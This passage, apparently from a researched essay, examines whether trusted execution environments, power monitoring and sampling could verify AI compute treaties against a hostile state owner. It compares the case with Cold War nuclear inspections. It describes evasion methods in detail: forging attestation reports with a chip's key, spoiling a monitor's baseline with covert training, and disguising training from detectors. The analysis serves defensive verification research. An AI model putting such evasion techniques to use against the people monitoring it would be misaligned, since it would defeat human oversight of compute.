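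Formal certification would not reassure a treaty verifier either. Common Criteria is an international scheme for evaluating security products against published profiles. According to ANSSI, none of the main server platforms from AMD, Arm and Intel had been through a Common Criteria evaluation by October 2025, and the scheme had no profile for programs that run remotely and are identified by attestation.

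Physical access makes the verifier's position worse. ANSSI notes that hardware attacks on such processors have already exposed secret keys. When researchers published more such attacks in 2025, Intel and AMD both replied that attacks requiring physical access were outside their products' threat models, SecurityWeek reported. In an October 2025 security bulletin, AMD gave this as its reason for planning no fix. AMD took a similar position on software side channels in *SNPeek*, its response to a research toolkit. It classed the leaks that a malicious host could observe as already known and out of scope, but pointed to features in its newer processors that address some of them.

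These exclusions are reasonable for the products' usual customers. A cloud company protects its server rooms with locks, guards and cameras because it would lose business if intruders reached the machines. But under a treaty, the guards work for the state whose cheating the check is meant to detect.

ANSSI advises customers who fear a targeted attack by their provider to choose a provider they trust, or to run their own machines in a physically controlled place. A treaty verifier can do neither, because it has to check the prover's machines. It could rerun samples of the work on its own hardware, but it would still depend on evidence from the prover's site about what ran there.

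A TEE failure also has different consequences. In a commercial cloud it may leak a customer's data, but under a treaty, a prover that obtains the key a genuine chip uses to sign its reports can produce valid reports about work that never happened. The verifier would see a correct signature and the expected fingerprints, and would have no reason to investigate.

ANSSI wrote its advice for people who rent computers, not for treaty negotiators. It recommends switching the protection on as an extra layer of defence, and a protected machine would be harder for an employee to attack without the owner's help. But the agency objects to relying on the protection when the owner is the opponent.

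### A vendor that answers to one of the governments

*Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), a study by the Athens security firm CENSUS, traced the certificates behind attestation reports on a Google Cloud server with an Intel processor and an NVIDIA H100 GPU. The certificate chain worked as Intel documents it. But Intel can derive the private key that certifies each processor's reports, so it could re-sign an altered report and the certificates would still look valid.

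CENSUS calls such an act malicious and unlikely. That is a fair judgement about a company whose customers would leave if they found out, but it is less reassuring when a government gives the order, particularly if the act harms only a foreign inspectorate.

The problem depends on which government can pressure the chipmaker. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all American companies. If the United States were the prover and China the verifier, China could not trust reports that American companies could forge on Washington's orders. If China were the prover and used the same chips, the United States might accept the reports, but China would have to worry that a deliberate weakness let American intelligence read its models. Chinese-made chips would reverse both problems.

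Checking NVIDIA's report doesn't independently confirm Intel's, because each report covers a different chip. Gloria Z thinks it would probably be unacceptable for a treaty to rely only on vendors with headquarters in the same country. Vendors don't promise protection against state-level attacks on the supply chain. ANSSI points out that the security of confidential computing assumes an honest, uncompromised manufacturer, which puts such attacks explicitly out of scope.

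### Why hardware auditability may be the deepest problem

The natural response to an untrusted vendor is to inspect its product. With software this can work well, because outsiders can compile published source code and compare fingerprints. CENSUS did this for the Intel program that signs attestation reports, and its own copy matched Intel's. It found no way to do the same for the TDX module, the Intel firmware that isolates protected virtual machines, so it had to take that fingerprint on trust. (An earlier paper, *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024), describes the module as open source with reproducible builds, so the two accounts conflict.)

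Inspectors can check software by compiling the code and comparing fingerprints, but hardware has no equivalent check. According to *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain*, a company can publish a chip's design, outsiders can review it, and mathematicians can prove parts of it correct, but nobody has a scalable way to verify that a particular chip matches the design. Attestation does not help, because a backdoor in the hardware need not change anything that the chip measures. The paper mentions some partial methods, which give less certainty than the software check. Inspectors can examine random samples, and Apple takes high-resolution images of components during manufacture and has a third party oversee hardware audits in its data centres.

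Even if a chip matched its design perfectly, someone else might have its keys. Gloria Z calls this the hardest part of the technology to accept. Anyone who has a copy of a chip's key, or can get the vendor to certify a new one, can in principle produce valid reports without having the chip. Auditors could inspect the vendor's factories, but then other people would have to trust the auditors.

This is why she considers hardware auditability the biggest obstacle to using TEEs for AI governance. Most other defects can be found and repaired, and the verifier can use attestation to check that the prover has installed the repair. But the hardware produces the attestation, so if the hardware is compromised or somebody else has its key, the report will list every repair as installed even when some are missing.

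She is nevertheless fairly optimistic. Projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra publish designs for security chips, and some of this work is already in commercial products, including Google's Chromebook laptops. Parties that distrust each other already use the same encryption algorithms and operating-system code, which anyone can inspect, and she expects security hardware to move slowly in the same direction. She also mentions physically unclonable functions, which derive a chip's identity from tiny manufacturing variations, so no vendor has to generate and keep a key.

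Open designs make a vendor's mistakes easier to find, but they offer much less protection against a vendor that publishes one design and manufactures another, which is the case a rival government would worry about. Some researchers have therefore turned to designs in which each side relies only on hardware it trusts.

### Who runs the attestation service

Attestation reports are long and technical, so customers often send them to an online service that returns a verdict. In the Gemini evaluations, for example, Google's own services returned the verdict on Google's machine. CENSUS warns that a customer who accepts a verdict without comparing it with the original report is trusting the service instead of the hardware. While testing Intel's attestation service, the firm found a bug, apparently an honest mistake, which showed that this risk exists in practice.

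Cloud companies also control much of what the reports describe. In *SoK*, Eisoldt, Küchenmeister and colleagues (2025) examined confidential virtual machines from the three largest providers, Amazon, Microsoft and Google. They found that all three kept control over critical parts of the software that customers have to trust, and that some also intervened in attestation itself.

On Microsoft's Azure, a layer of Microsoft software sits between the customer's virtual machine and the chip. It requests the attestation report once, at start-up, and gives customers that stored copy if they ask later. Microsoft's optional verification service is closed source, and customers can check its fingerprint only against a value that Microsoft supplies. Amazon lets customers fetch fresh reports directly from the hardware, and its start-up firmware is open source. But an Amazon tool modifies the customer's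 operating system before launch, and the report does not cover the modified system.

A hospital or bank may accept this, since it trusts the cloud company in many other ways. Under a treaty, the cloud company may be the prover or take orders from it. It could then approve an unprotected machine, or put its own code inside a protected one, without breaking into any chip. The verifier would first lose its assurance that the machine's code and results had not been tampered with, and then the confidentiality of any secret tests it sent to the machine.

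This assumption is easier to replace than the others. CENSUS also checked Intel's reports by hand, using certificates that Intel publishes, without relying on a service to verify them. A verifier could do this with its own software. ANSSI recommends a similar arrangement for commercial customers, in which a party other than the cloud provider holds the decryption keys and releases them only after a successful attestation. This makes the system less reliable, because it stops if either party's infrastructure fails.

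### What the security reviews covered

Security firms have examined some of these products, and developers can cite the results. Pey, Gazdag and Costa (2025), in *Confidential Space Security Assessment*, report on a review of Confidential Space, a Google service that runs sensitive programs inside TEEs. Google commissioned the review from their employer, NCC Group. Three consultants spent 34 person-days on the review in May and early June 2025. They read the source code of the program that launches customers' work, examined the protected machine's configuration, and tested its exchanges with the attestation services. They reported twelve issues, seven of low severity and five informational, and no major vulnerability.

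In the reviewed version, Google ran the machines, Intel checked the attestation reports, and Amazon stored the customer's encrypted data and the keys. Someone who compromised Intel's service would still have needed an accomplice inside Google to reach the data. This arrangement would reassure a business that feared one dishonest company, but it would do much less to reassure the Chinese government, because all three companies are subject to American law.

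Pey and colleagues' threat model includes a government that weakens TDX, the technology that isolates the protected machine, by tampering with Intel's designs, factories or firmware. They did not test this scenario because TDX was outside the scope of their review. The only existing defences they list against it are checks on the reports that TDX produces. The scenario also includes theft of the key that signs those reports, so a successful attacker could probably pass the checks.

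CENSUS worked more independently than NCC Group, although it got early access to the machines through a Google preview programme and sent Google and Intel its first draft for comment. It found that the processor's and the GPU's attestation both worked, but Intel's combined check of the two did not yet work on Google Cloud, so the team linked them by hand. It also found a gap between the two attestation reports, because the GPU's report covers the firmware on the GPU but not the driver, the software on the main processor that controls the GPU. A malicious driver could undermine the encrypted connection between the processor and the GPU, so a verifier has to check the driver separately.

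A treaty inspectorate could use these findings as a checklist. But the CENSUS team worked from inside a rented machine, as a customer would, rather than as an operator trying to deceive that customer. Although Eisoldt and colleagues did treat the cloud provider as untrustworthy, they assumed that the hardware worked correctly and left out side channels. None of the three studies included attacks by someone with an owner's physical access to the system. They are good evidence about the software around the chip, but they would not have found the problems that a state owner is best placed to cause.

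### Computing that nobody declared

The pilots left out whatever else the participants were running. Under a treaty, that may decide whether the agreement works.

Gloria Z argues that verification is much harder for AI than for nuclear weapons. A dangerous model does not necessarily need rare materials that give off detectable radiation, and the nearest equivalent to uranium is the supply of advanced chips.

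Her example of a data centre that secretly uses 1% of its 10,000 GPUs shows how little hidden capacity a cheat needs. Undeclared data centres make the problem worse. On the same rough assumption of 10¹⁵ operations a second for each GPU, 1,000 GPUs at an undeclared site would pass 10²⁴ operations in less than 12 days. The prover could meanwhile run its declared sites honestly, so every attestation report would be true.

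Confidential computing may even help a state conceal extra work inside a declared site, because it would hide an undeclared job's memory from an inspector who could examine the rest of the server.

Gloria Z suggests that verifiers combine recomputation with several other sources of information to estimate how much work a known site is doing:

- Power use and network traffic differ between training and inference, so a verifier can compare them with the declared work.
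- Chips have internal counters that record their activity. These give more detail, but researchers have shown that such counters can also leak secrets from a TEE, so better accounting may cost some confidentiality.
- A verifier can send a surprise challenge that requires a quick calculation on data that a GPU claims to hold in memory. If something else is occupying the memory, the answer arrives late.

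A cheating state would have to keep its false account consistent across all of these at once, which is much harder than forging one report. But she still describes a tight limit on unaccounted computing as extremely difficult to achieve, even at a site the verifier knows about. The verifier cannot use any of these methods at a site it does not know about.

### Guards, cameras and the need to stay hidden

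The main reason to doubt that a hostile owner has every advantage is that a state which has joined a treaty is usually a covert adversary in Aumann and Lindell's sense, meaning it wants to avoid being caught. Unlike an open attacker, which can fail repeatedly and try again, it may lose everything it hoped to gain after one visible failure.

A treaty can make tampering harder to hide. Vendors exclude physical attacks because they assume that somebody is guarding the machines, and a treaty could make that true by having the verifier do part of the guarding. Inspectors from several countries could watch the server rooms, put cameras and seals on the equipment, and remove randomly chosen machines for examination. An owner who wanted to tamper with a server would then have to do it unobserved, return it in a condition that passed inspection, and explain any time it was off.

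On this view, the verifier needs enough separate safeguards that a state would find its odds of getting past all of them, every time, unattractive, even if the TEE could not withstand unlimited attack.

Guards and cameras seem useful against attacks that require repeated access to monitored machines, but less so against several others. A state that obtained a chip's key before the guards arrived would not have to touch the chip again. Joint guarding from the factory onwards could help with new chips, but not with the large number already installed. If the vendor cooperates, the forgery could take place in an office far from the data centre and its cameras. A state can also rehearse an attack on its own copies of the equipment until it works reliably, so the first attempt on a monitored machine need not carry a high risk of failure.

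When a report does not match, the prover can blame a fault, and without a measured rate of false alarms nobody can judge how believable that excuse is. Before relying on deterrence, the parties would need to agree on how to investigate a mismatch and how much more the prover must disclose at each stage.

### Which gaps engineering could close

Many of the known weaknesses are ordinary engineering problems. Gloria Z counts software bugs, outdated versions and incomplete measurements among these, and expects years of attack and repair to reduce them. AI systems that are good at finding vulnerabilities would make attacks easier and repairs faster.

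ANSSI asks cloud providers to let customers check every piece of software from the moment the machine starts, which was not possible on the confidential virtual machines they offered in 2025. Customers with enough expertise can already do these checks on dedicated hardware, and a treaty could require them.

Vendors can also fix flaws that their threat models exclude. In *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, AMD announced firmware updates for a flaw that an attacker could exploit only with physical access. AMD described the flaw as out of scope but provided the updates as an additional layer of defence. Engineers can therefore defend against some physical attacks, although fixing one flaw does not guarantee resistance to the next.

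Other improvements are technically plausible, but no customer is paying for them. These include open chip designs, supply chains that outsiders can inspect, and processors that give up some speed for security. Gloria Z observes that a company gains a lot by making a private AI service good enough for its users, but very little by making it withstand a hostile state. Governments that want these features for a treaty would probably have to fund them or make them a condition of buying chips.

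Better engineering can reduce the need to trust vendors, but it can't remove it. Designs can limit how many people could forge a report and divide the ability to forge one among companies in different countries. Whether a government will pressure a company within its jurisdiction still depends on laws, the company's willingness to resist, and what the government expects to happen if others find out.

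Better TEEs would help least with hidden data centres. Scher and Thiergart suggest chips that report their own location, but these would help only if the verifier could trust the reports, and they would not cover older chips that a state had put aside before the treaty began.

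## How much can a cooperative test tell us about a hostile owner?

A trial in which everyone wanted the check to succeed could still be some evidence that the check would catch a hostile state. Under the law of likelihood, the trial supports that claim if its result was more likely with a check that would catch a hostile state than with one that would not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Likelihood Ratios, Likelihoodism, and the Law of Likelihood*, the strength of the support depends only on the ratio of these two probabilities. If the result was 90% likely either way, the ratio is one and the trial is no evidence.

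Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), a collection of his articles for the CIA, applies the same idea to intelligence work. It advises analysts to look for evidence that separates one explanation from another. The chapter "Analysis of Competing Hypotheses" gives the example of a fever, which is good evidence that a patient is ill but poor evidence of which illness, because many illnesses cause it. Likewise, a successful demonstration is weak evidence that a tool would resist a hostile state if tools that would fail against one also tend to succeed in demonstrations.

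### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented for illustration. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that two organisations can operate a certain tool together. A trial has a 90% chance of success if they can and a 10% chance if they can't, because engineers may get a bad tool through one session by fixing things by hand. Out of 100 such tools, 45 of the 50 operable ones would succeed, and so would 5 of the 50 inoperable ones. Operable tools account for 45 of the 50 successes, so a success should raise the observer's estimate to 90%.

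Suppose the observer already expects a tool to run, but gives it a 20% chance of resisting a state that owns the machines. A cooperative trial is 95% likely to succeed if the tool would resist a state and 90% likely if it wouldn't. The small gap is there because careful engineers tend to build tools that both run smoothly and withstand attack. Out of 1,000 such tools, 190 of the 200 resistant ones would succeed, and so would 720 of the other 800. Resistant tools account for 190 of the 910 successes, or about 21%, so a successful trial raises the observer's estimate by about one percentage point.

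Testing with a red team makes a tool that couldn't resist a state less likely to pass. Suppose a tool that would resist a state has a 90% chance of surviving the red team's attacks, and a tool that wouldn't has a 30% chance, because red teams miss some flaws that a state would find. If 200 out of 1,000 tools are resistant, 180 of them would survive, along with 240 of the others. A surviving tool would then have about a 43% chance of being resistant.

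| Claim | Test | Chance before | Success if the claim is true | Success if it is false | Chance after success | Chance after failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two organisations can operate the tool | Willing operator | 50% | 90% | 10% | 90% | 10% |
| The tool resists a state | Willing operator | 20% | 95% | 90% | 21% | 11% |
| The tool resists a state | Red team | 20% | 90% | 30% | 43% | 3% |

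How much surviving a red team should raise confidence in a tool depends on how many vulnerable tools the team would catch. If 80% of the vulnerable tools survived, surviving would raise the chance that a tool is resistant only from 20% to 22%. The same reasoning applies to NCC Group's review of Google's Confidential Space, which left the underlying Intel technology out of scope. A clean report was about as likely with a backdoor in that technology as without one.

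The first row also assumes the public would hear about failures. If three pairs of organisations try an inoperable tool and announce only successes, the chance of at least one announcement is 27%, not 10%. An announced success then raises the chance that organisations can operate the tool from 50% to 79%, instead of 90%. OpenMined did disclose that its 2024 pilot missed its main milestone, but companies have little reason to publicise a trial that their lawyers stopped.

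### Why a failure counts for more than a success

In the second row, a success raises the chance of resistance by one point, while a failure lowers it by nine. A failure has the larger effect because the observer gave success a 91% probability, and an expected result can't change a careful observer's mind as much as a surprising one can.

A tool also has to run before it can catch anybody. If the observer gives a new tool a 50% chance of running, and a 40% chance of resisting a state if it runs, the overall chance of resistance is again 20%. With the first row's probabilities of success, a successful demonstration raises the chance of resistance to 36%, because it mostly rules out the possibility that the tool doesn't work. A second success raises it to almost 40%, and further successes with willing operators can never raise it above 40%. If the first demonstration fails instead, the chance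 falls to 4%.

The first trial of an untried tool can be valuable evidence, even about security, because it can show that the tool works at all. But cloud companies already sell protected GPUs, and few people doubt that attestation runs on them. Another successful demonstration adds very little to the case that attestation would stop a state from cheating.

Recent experiments on power monitoring show the same asymmetry in measured data. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a probe around the power supply of one NVIDIA H200 GPU and recorded the current while the GPU answered requests or sat idle, as its operator had declared. He trained software on these recordings, then used a second set to decide how unusual the current had to be to trigger an alarm. The monitor caught all 188 periods of training that he hid among ordinary requests, and it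 raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of honest work.

Kimpson then spoiled the baseline recordings in different ways. When he left idle time out of both sets, the monitor raised an alarm for 99.97% of the time the GPU was idle. He calls this a loud failure. A trial with a willing operator would expose it within minutes, and observers would be right to reject the monitor.

When Kimpson left idle time out of the first set but kept it in the second, the alarm threshold rose so high that the monitor missed all 188 periods of hidden training. It also raised no false alarms, so an inspector who had watched only honest work would have seen a slightly better record from it than from the working monitor. Kimpson writes that a lack of alarms is no evidence that a monitor works.

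That silent failure could happen by accident, but an operator can also cause one by secretly training a model while the verifier records the baseline. Adding 90 seconds of training to the roughly 28 minutes of recordings used to set the alarm threshold completely hid one kind of covert run. Honest work set off no more alarms than before, and possibly fewer.

These experiments used one GPU and a small model, so the exact figures won't carry over to a data centre. But demonstrations with willing operators are good for finding obvious failures and nearly useless for finding those that leave no visible sign. Heuer similarly warns analysts that they shouldn't expect to find evidence of a well-planned deception, so a lack of evidence is no reason to dismiss the possibility.

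### What honest runs can measure

Willing operators can provide good evidence about false alarms, although none of the five demonstrations reported a false-alarm rate. If a check raises no alarm in 100 honest runs, the true rate could still be above zero. If the rate is p, the chance of 100 clean runs is (1 − p)^100, which falls to 5% when p is about 3%, so 3% is the 95% upper bound on the rate. For larger trials, the bound is roughly three divided by the number of clean runs.

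At 10,000 checks a day, a 3% false alarm rate would mean 300 false alarms a day. The operators would need about 30,000 clean runs to lower the bound to one a day. A pilot in which people approve each computation on a call would fall far short of that number, but an automated system could reach it in a few weeks.

Real detectors have had false-alarm rates of this size. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a classifier that recognises training from a GPU's own sensor readings, such as power and temperature. It wrongly flagged 3.06% of non-training work, which would mean 306 false alarms at 10,000 checks of such work a day.

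The length of the test matters as well. Kimpson's monitor raised no alarm while the GPU answered ordinary requests, but he had only 0.475 hours of such recordings from the day of the test. That puts the upper bound at 6.3 alarms an hour for a single GPU, or 63,000 an hour across 10,000 GPUs. The real rate is probably much lower, but half an hour of recordings is too little to show that.

Runs also need to vary in the ways that real use would vary. In a separate check, Kimpson built a detector from four minutes of normal work in one recording. It flagged 11% of the rest of that recording but 29% of the same kind of work on other days. A hundred clean runs on one machine in one afternoon are therefore weaker evidence than the 3% bound implies.

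False alarms weaken deterrence because they make real violations harder to pick out. Suppose a data centre runs a million jobs a day and the verifier checks a random 1% of them, or 10,000 jobs. If 300 of the million are illicit, about three will be in the sample. Even if the check flags all three, it could also raise as many as 300 false alarms, in which case any given alarm would have only about a 1% chance of being genuine. Inspectors who have learned to dismiss alarms would probably dismiss these three too.

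False alarms are also dangerous. Cankaya warns in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that an agreement will soon collapse if the verifier treats every malfunction as a violation. He wants tests that identify typical false alarms and their causes, and willing operators are well placed to run them.

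Tests on honest machines can even improve security directly. GPUs do low-precision arithmetic in parallel, so the same calculation may come out slightly differently each time. A verifier who reruns a job must then tolerate small mismatches, and a cheat can hide changes within that tolerance. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) describes a way to predict a language model's exact output on several generations of NVIDIA chips. If this works reliably on honest machines, a verifier can demand an exact match, and a cheat can no longer hide changes that way.

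A hostile owner can change the false alarm rate. A state planning to cheat could first run its machines badly for a few months to get the verifier used to frequent faults. A rate measured with honest operators is the right baseline for spotting this, but it doesn't predict what a dishonest operator's machines will do.

### What only an opponent can show

Deterrence works only if the chance of detection times the loss from being caught exceeds the expected gain from cheating. In theory, random sampling can make detection likely at little cost.

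Suppose again that a state runs 300 illicit workloads and the verifier samples 1% of all workloads at random. The chance that the sample misses all 300 is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so the verifier catches at least one about 95% of the time. If the state weighs success and exposure by their probabilities, this deters it unless it values success at more than 19 times what it would lose from exposure.

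The calculation assumes that the verifier recognises every illicit workload it samples. A cheat will disguise the work, though, perhaps by making training look like answering requests. Let s be the share of workloads sampled, r the chance of recognising an illicit one in the sample, and n the number of illicit workloads. The chance of detection is then

1 − (1 − s × r)^n.

If the cheat cuts r from 100% to 5%, detection falls from 95% to about 14%. At 14%, a state will cheat if it values success at more than about a sixth of what it would lose if exposed. To get back to 95%, the verifier would have to sample about 20% of all workloads, which would use roughly a fifth of the data centre's capacity if rerunning a job takes as much computing as the original. Cankaya thinks that governments and companies will accept a verification system only if it costs less than 10% of the monitored hardware,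 and ideally less than 1%.

Published designs for sampling make similar assumptions. *IMMACULATE* (2026), a proposal for auditing companies that serve language models, gives an example in which the provider cheats on 10% of requests and the method recognises only 1% of the dishonest answers. About 3,000 audits would then give a 95% chance of catching the provider, however many requests it handles. But if the provider found a way to cut recognition to 0.1%, the auditor would need about 30,000.

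Sampling is also less likely to catch a few important items than many small ones. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) describes a way to check a language model's computation by dividing it into chunks and demanding a mathematical proof for some of them. For one large model, the method draws three of 161 chunks at random, so a single false chunk has a 1.863% chance of being checked. A state that could break a treaty with one decisive workload would face a similarly low chance of being caught, not the 95% in the example with 300.

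A demonstration with a willing operator can measure s, and it can show how much each check costs. It can't measure r, because a willing operator doesn't disguise anything. The few studies that have tried disguises suggest that r can fall a long way:

- Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the current drawn by one GPU running 17 openly available models. A detector that had seen only undisguised work caught 94–100% of open training. Against one type of disguised training it caught 30–74%, depending on the model.
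- Rahman and Tajdari's first classifier was right 97.6% of the time on new, undisguised work. Against their first set of disguises its accuracy was between 6% and 96%, depending on the disguise, and against the second set it was between 0% and 91%.

The 94–100% and 97.6% figures came from careful measurements and were correct for the test conditions, but they were poor predictors of how the detectors would perform once someone tried to evade them. Anyone who had seen only those figures would have thought the detectors nearly finished.

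The studies also show why adversarial tests are worthwhile. Gargiulo and Kulp's detector caught 48–88% of the hardest type of disguise after training on three others, and adding a rule to detect a telltale dip in power raised that to 98–100%. Rahman and Tajdari retrained their classifier after every round, and it then recognised every disguise it had been trained on. In the last round, they let the evader study the previous classifier's inner workings. When they retrained a classifier on all but one of that round's disguises, it caught 43–87% of the one left out.

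These results don't settle the value of r for a treaty, since the same researchers designed both the disguises and the detectors. Rahman and Tajdari also assume that the owner can't tamper with the GPU's sensors, which is a strong assumption when the owner is a state. Kimpson and Gargiulo and Kulp avoid this assumption by using a probe that the verifier owns, but somebody would have to guard it. A state with years to prepare could probably find better disguises than a small research team did. Trials in which people plant violations for the verifier to find would give better estimates, provided those people try hard to hide them.

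### Are the probabilities just guesses?

A supporter of the existing demonstrations could object that the 20%, 95% and 90% in the worked example are invented, so the calculation only makes an opinion look precise. Some statisticians would agree. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, likelihoodists accept such comparisons only when the probabilities are objective, as they are for a coin with a known bias. No one can work out the objective probability that an insecure verification tool will run smoothly in Google's cloud.

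The objection is weaker than it seems against the conclusion about willing operators, because that conclusion barely depends on the exact numbers. If a resistant tool has a 95% chance of success and a vulnerable one has a 90% chance, a success raises an observer's probability that the tool is resistant from 5% to 5.3%, or from 50% to 51.4%. A larger change would require vulnerable tools to fail often with willing operators. Even if every resistant tool succeeded and half of the vulnerable ones failed, a success would raise the probability only from 20% to 33%.

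There is little reason to think that vulnerable tools fail that often. Kimpson's blind monitor ran without trouble on honest work. Researchers have been bypassing the protections in commercial TEEs for ten years, as ANSSI observes, while the same products kept running customers' jobs. Whatever the exact probability, insecure tools evidently tend to work well for people who aren't attacking them.

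We can also reach the same verdict without starting probabilities. The philosopher Deborah Mayo argues that a claim has passed a severe test only if the test would probably have found the claim false if it were false. In *Error Statistics versus Bayes Factor Tests* (2025), she calls this probability the test's severity. In an earlier talk, *Severe Testing* (2019), she said that, at a minimum, a claim hasn't passed a severe test if nobody has done much to refute it. The Gemini evaluations tested fairly severely whether Google's lawyers and engineers would go along with such a system, because they could easily have refused. But nobody tried to find out whether the system would withstand Google, so the evaluations hardly tested that.

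The objection is much stronger against the red team figure. If vulnerable tools have a 10% chance of surviving the red team, survival raises the probability that a tool is resistant from 20% to 69%. If they have a 70% chance, the probability rises only to 24%. That range covers most of the disagreement two governments could have, and choosing a point in it means guessing how much better a rival's intelligence service is than the red team. The calculation still depends on that guess, but the two governments can use it to see which number they disagree about and what kind of test might narrow the gap.

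Governments have had to make such judgements before. An article in War on the Rocks recounts that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to police a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists couldn't always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, and each number was a political judgement about how much uncertainty a government could accept, rather than a figure from the seismologists. The talks failed to produce a comprehensive ban, and the treaty signed later that year left out underground tests.

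## Did exercises with cooperating hosts help nuclear and chemical arms control?

The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty left underground nuclear tests legal, and for the next three decades governments and private scientists tried out ways to verify limits on them. They also rehearsed inspections for the dismantling of warheads and for a ban on chemical weapons. Some hosts were the inspectors' rivals, others were allies or colleagues, and in one exercise the organisers told the hosts to cheat.

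### A rival that agreed to host

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the size of the Hiroshima bomb. Both governments said they were keeping to the limit, but the US Senate did not approve the treaty until 1990. The official objection was to how the yield (explosive power) of Soviet tests was measured. Seismologists estimated it from shock waves that reached stations abroad, using a formula based mainly on American tests in Nevada. Hot rock under Nevada weakens the waves, so an equal explosion in Kazakhstan looked bigger. In 1965 the formula gave 300 kilotons for an American explosion in Alaska whose real yield was 80.

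According to van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, the US government adopted only about half of the correction that the data suggested. From 1981 it accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations that a proper correction would have explained. Both authors had a stake in the argument. Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group that campaigned for a test ban, and van der Vink worked for a university consortium that later installed seismic stations in the Soviet Union.

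On 28 May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put three seismic stations around the main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, and three around the American site in Nevada. *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program* (Berger, Brune and colleagues, 1987) recounts that an American team set up the first Soviet station on 9 July. The Council's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) puts the first year's cost at $2.4 million and gives the purpose as showing that verification was no obstacle to a test ban, so the organisers had chosen their conclusion before they collected any data.

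The Soviet Union was observing a moratorium on testing, so the stations had no nuclear explosions to record. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that the Soviet government had not decided whether to let the Americans monitor any later tests. Thomas Cochran, the Council scientist who conceived the project, thought the government might not want precise measurements. Soviet testing resumed in February 1987, and in June a new agreement moved the stations. That September, American and Soviet scientists set off three large chemical explosions near the site to find out how well the instruments worked. Few people had expected the Soviet Union to let a rival's equipment onto sensitive territory, but it still controlled what the equipment could record.

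The two governments went further in 1988 with the Joint Verification Experiment. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*, specialists from both countries' weapons laboratories met in Geneva in 1987 to help diplomats resolve the dispute over yields. They agreed that each country would explode one nuclear device at its own test site and that both would measure the explosion. The American test took place in Nevada on 17 August 1988, and the Soviet test followed at Semipalatinsk in September.

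The Americans wanted to promote a method called CORRTEX, in which engineers lower an electrical cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The expanding shock wave crushes the cable, and the speed at which the cable shortens gives an estimate of the yield. In Nevada, van der Vink and Paine report, CORRTEX gave readings of 155 to 163 kilotons, above the legal limit. American officials said the test was within the limit, and the Soviet news agency TASS announced that distant Soviet seismic stations had measured 140 kilotons. These figures are compatible, because CORRTEX was supposed to be accurate to within a factor of 1.3, so a reading of 163 could come from an explosion of about 125. It was better to learn in an experiment than in a crisis that CORRTEX could make a test both sides considered legal look like a violation.

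The experiment could not show what a dishonest host might do with the same equipment. For explosions near the limit, a one-metre error in the distance between bomb and cable changes the estimate by about 50 kilotons, so a host that secretly placed its bomb a metre further away than declared could have hidden a large violation. Seismic measurements had a similar weakness, because the 1974 agreement relied on each side announcing the yields of a few tests so that the other could correct its formula for estimating yield from seismic signals. A host that understated those yields would make every later test look smaller, much as a GPU owner can spoil a power monitor by training a model while the verifier records the baseline. On-site measurement during the experiment let each government check the other's figures. Outsiders could not repeat the check because the United States refused to release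 the Soviet yield data, although the Soviet Union had reportedly given permission.

### A host with orders to cheat

All the participants in Field Test 34, held in 1967, were American, and some had orders to deceive the others. The United States had offered to transfer 60,000 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium from destroyed weapons to peaceful uses if the Soviet Union transferred 40,000 kilograms in the same way. The test was part of Project Cloud Gap, which the Defense Department and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency ran to find out whether possible arms control measures were technically feasible, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Project CLOUD GAP*.

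The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's final report, *Demonstrated Destruction of Nuclear Weapons* (1969), describes four months of inspections at four weapons plants. Teams made up almost entirely of serving military officers examined 40 real weapons due for retirement and 32 fakes. Some teams saw only the outside of each weapon. Others could also look through its access doors, use radiation instruments or study X-ray images. Government specialists counted the secrets that each level of access exposed.

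| Access | Secret items exposed | Real weapons correctly identified | Fakes correctly identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside only | 34 | 85% | 3% |
| Access doors | 41 | 90% | 40% |
| Radiation instruments | 60 | 92% | 53% |
| X-ray images | 112 | 95% | 62% |

The designers built the fakes to pass at the lower levels, and inspectors had instructions to call a weapon real unless they had a plausible reason not to. Even so, inspectors with X-ray images missed more than a third of the fakes. They also called between 5% and 15% of the real weapons fake, which under a treaty would mean accusing an honest state.

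The cheating in the laboratories was more successful. Inspectors analysed samples of uranium and plutonium on the host's equipment, and the hosts had tampered with 187 of the 504 operations. In one trick, technicians added iron, which looks like uranium in a chemical test, and altered the instrument that measures iron so that it showed about a tenth of the true amount. The inspectors caught seven attempts out of 187, or 4%, mostly because of the hosts' mistakes. An altered instrument malfunctioned and showed so little iron that it contradicted what the inspectors could see. Another attempt failed when a technician remarked, in front of the inspectors, that someone had changed a part of the machine the night before. The hosts corrected each mistake, and the last team, three experienced laboratory scientists, caught none of the 12 attempts made against it. (Twelve attempts are too few to establish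 that such a team would always fail. A team with a 20% chance of catching each attempt would miss all 12 about 7% of the time.)

The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency thought that even a 4% chance of detection would probably tend to deter a host. This makes sense if a state has to cheat repeatedly. If it rigged 20 samples and the chances of detection were independent, it would face about a 53% risk of getting caught at least once. But the agency added that the tricks it had tried were fairly simple, and that a state would have more time to practise than the laboratory staff did.

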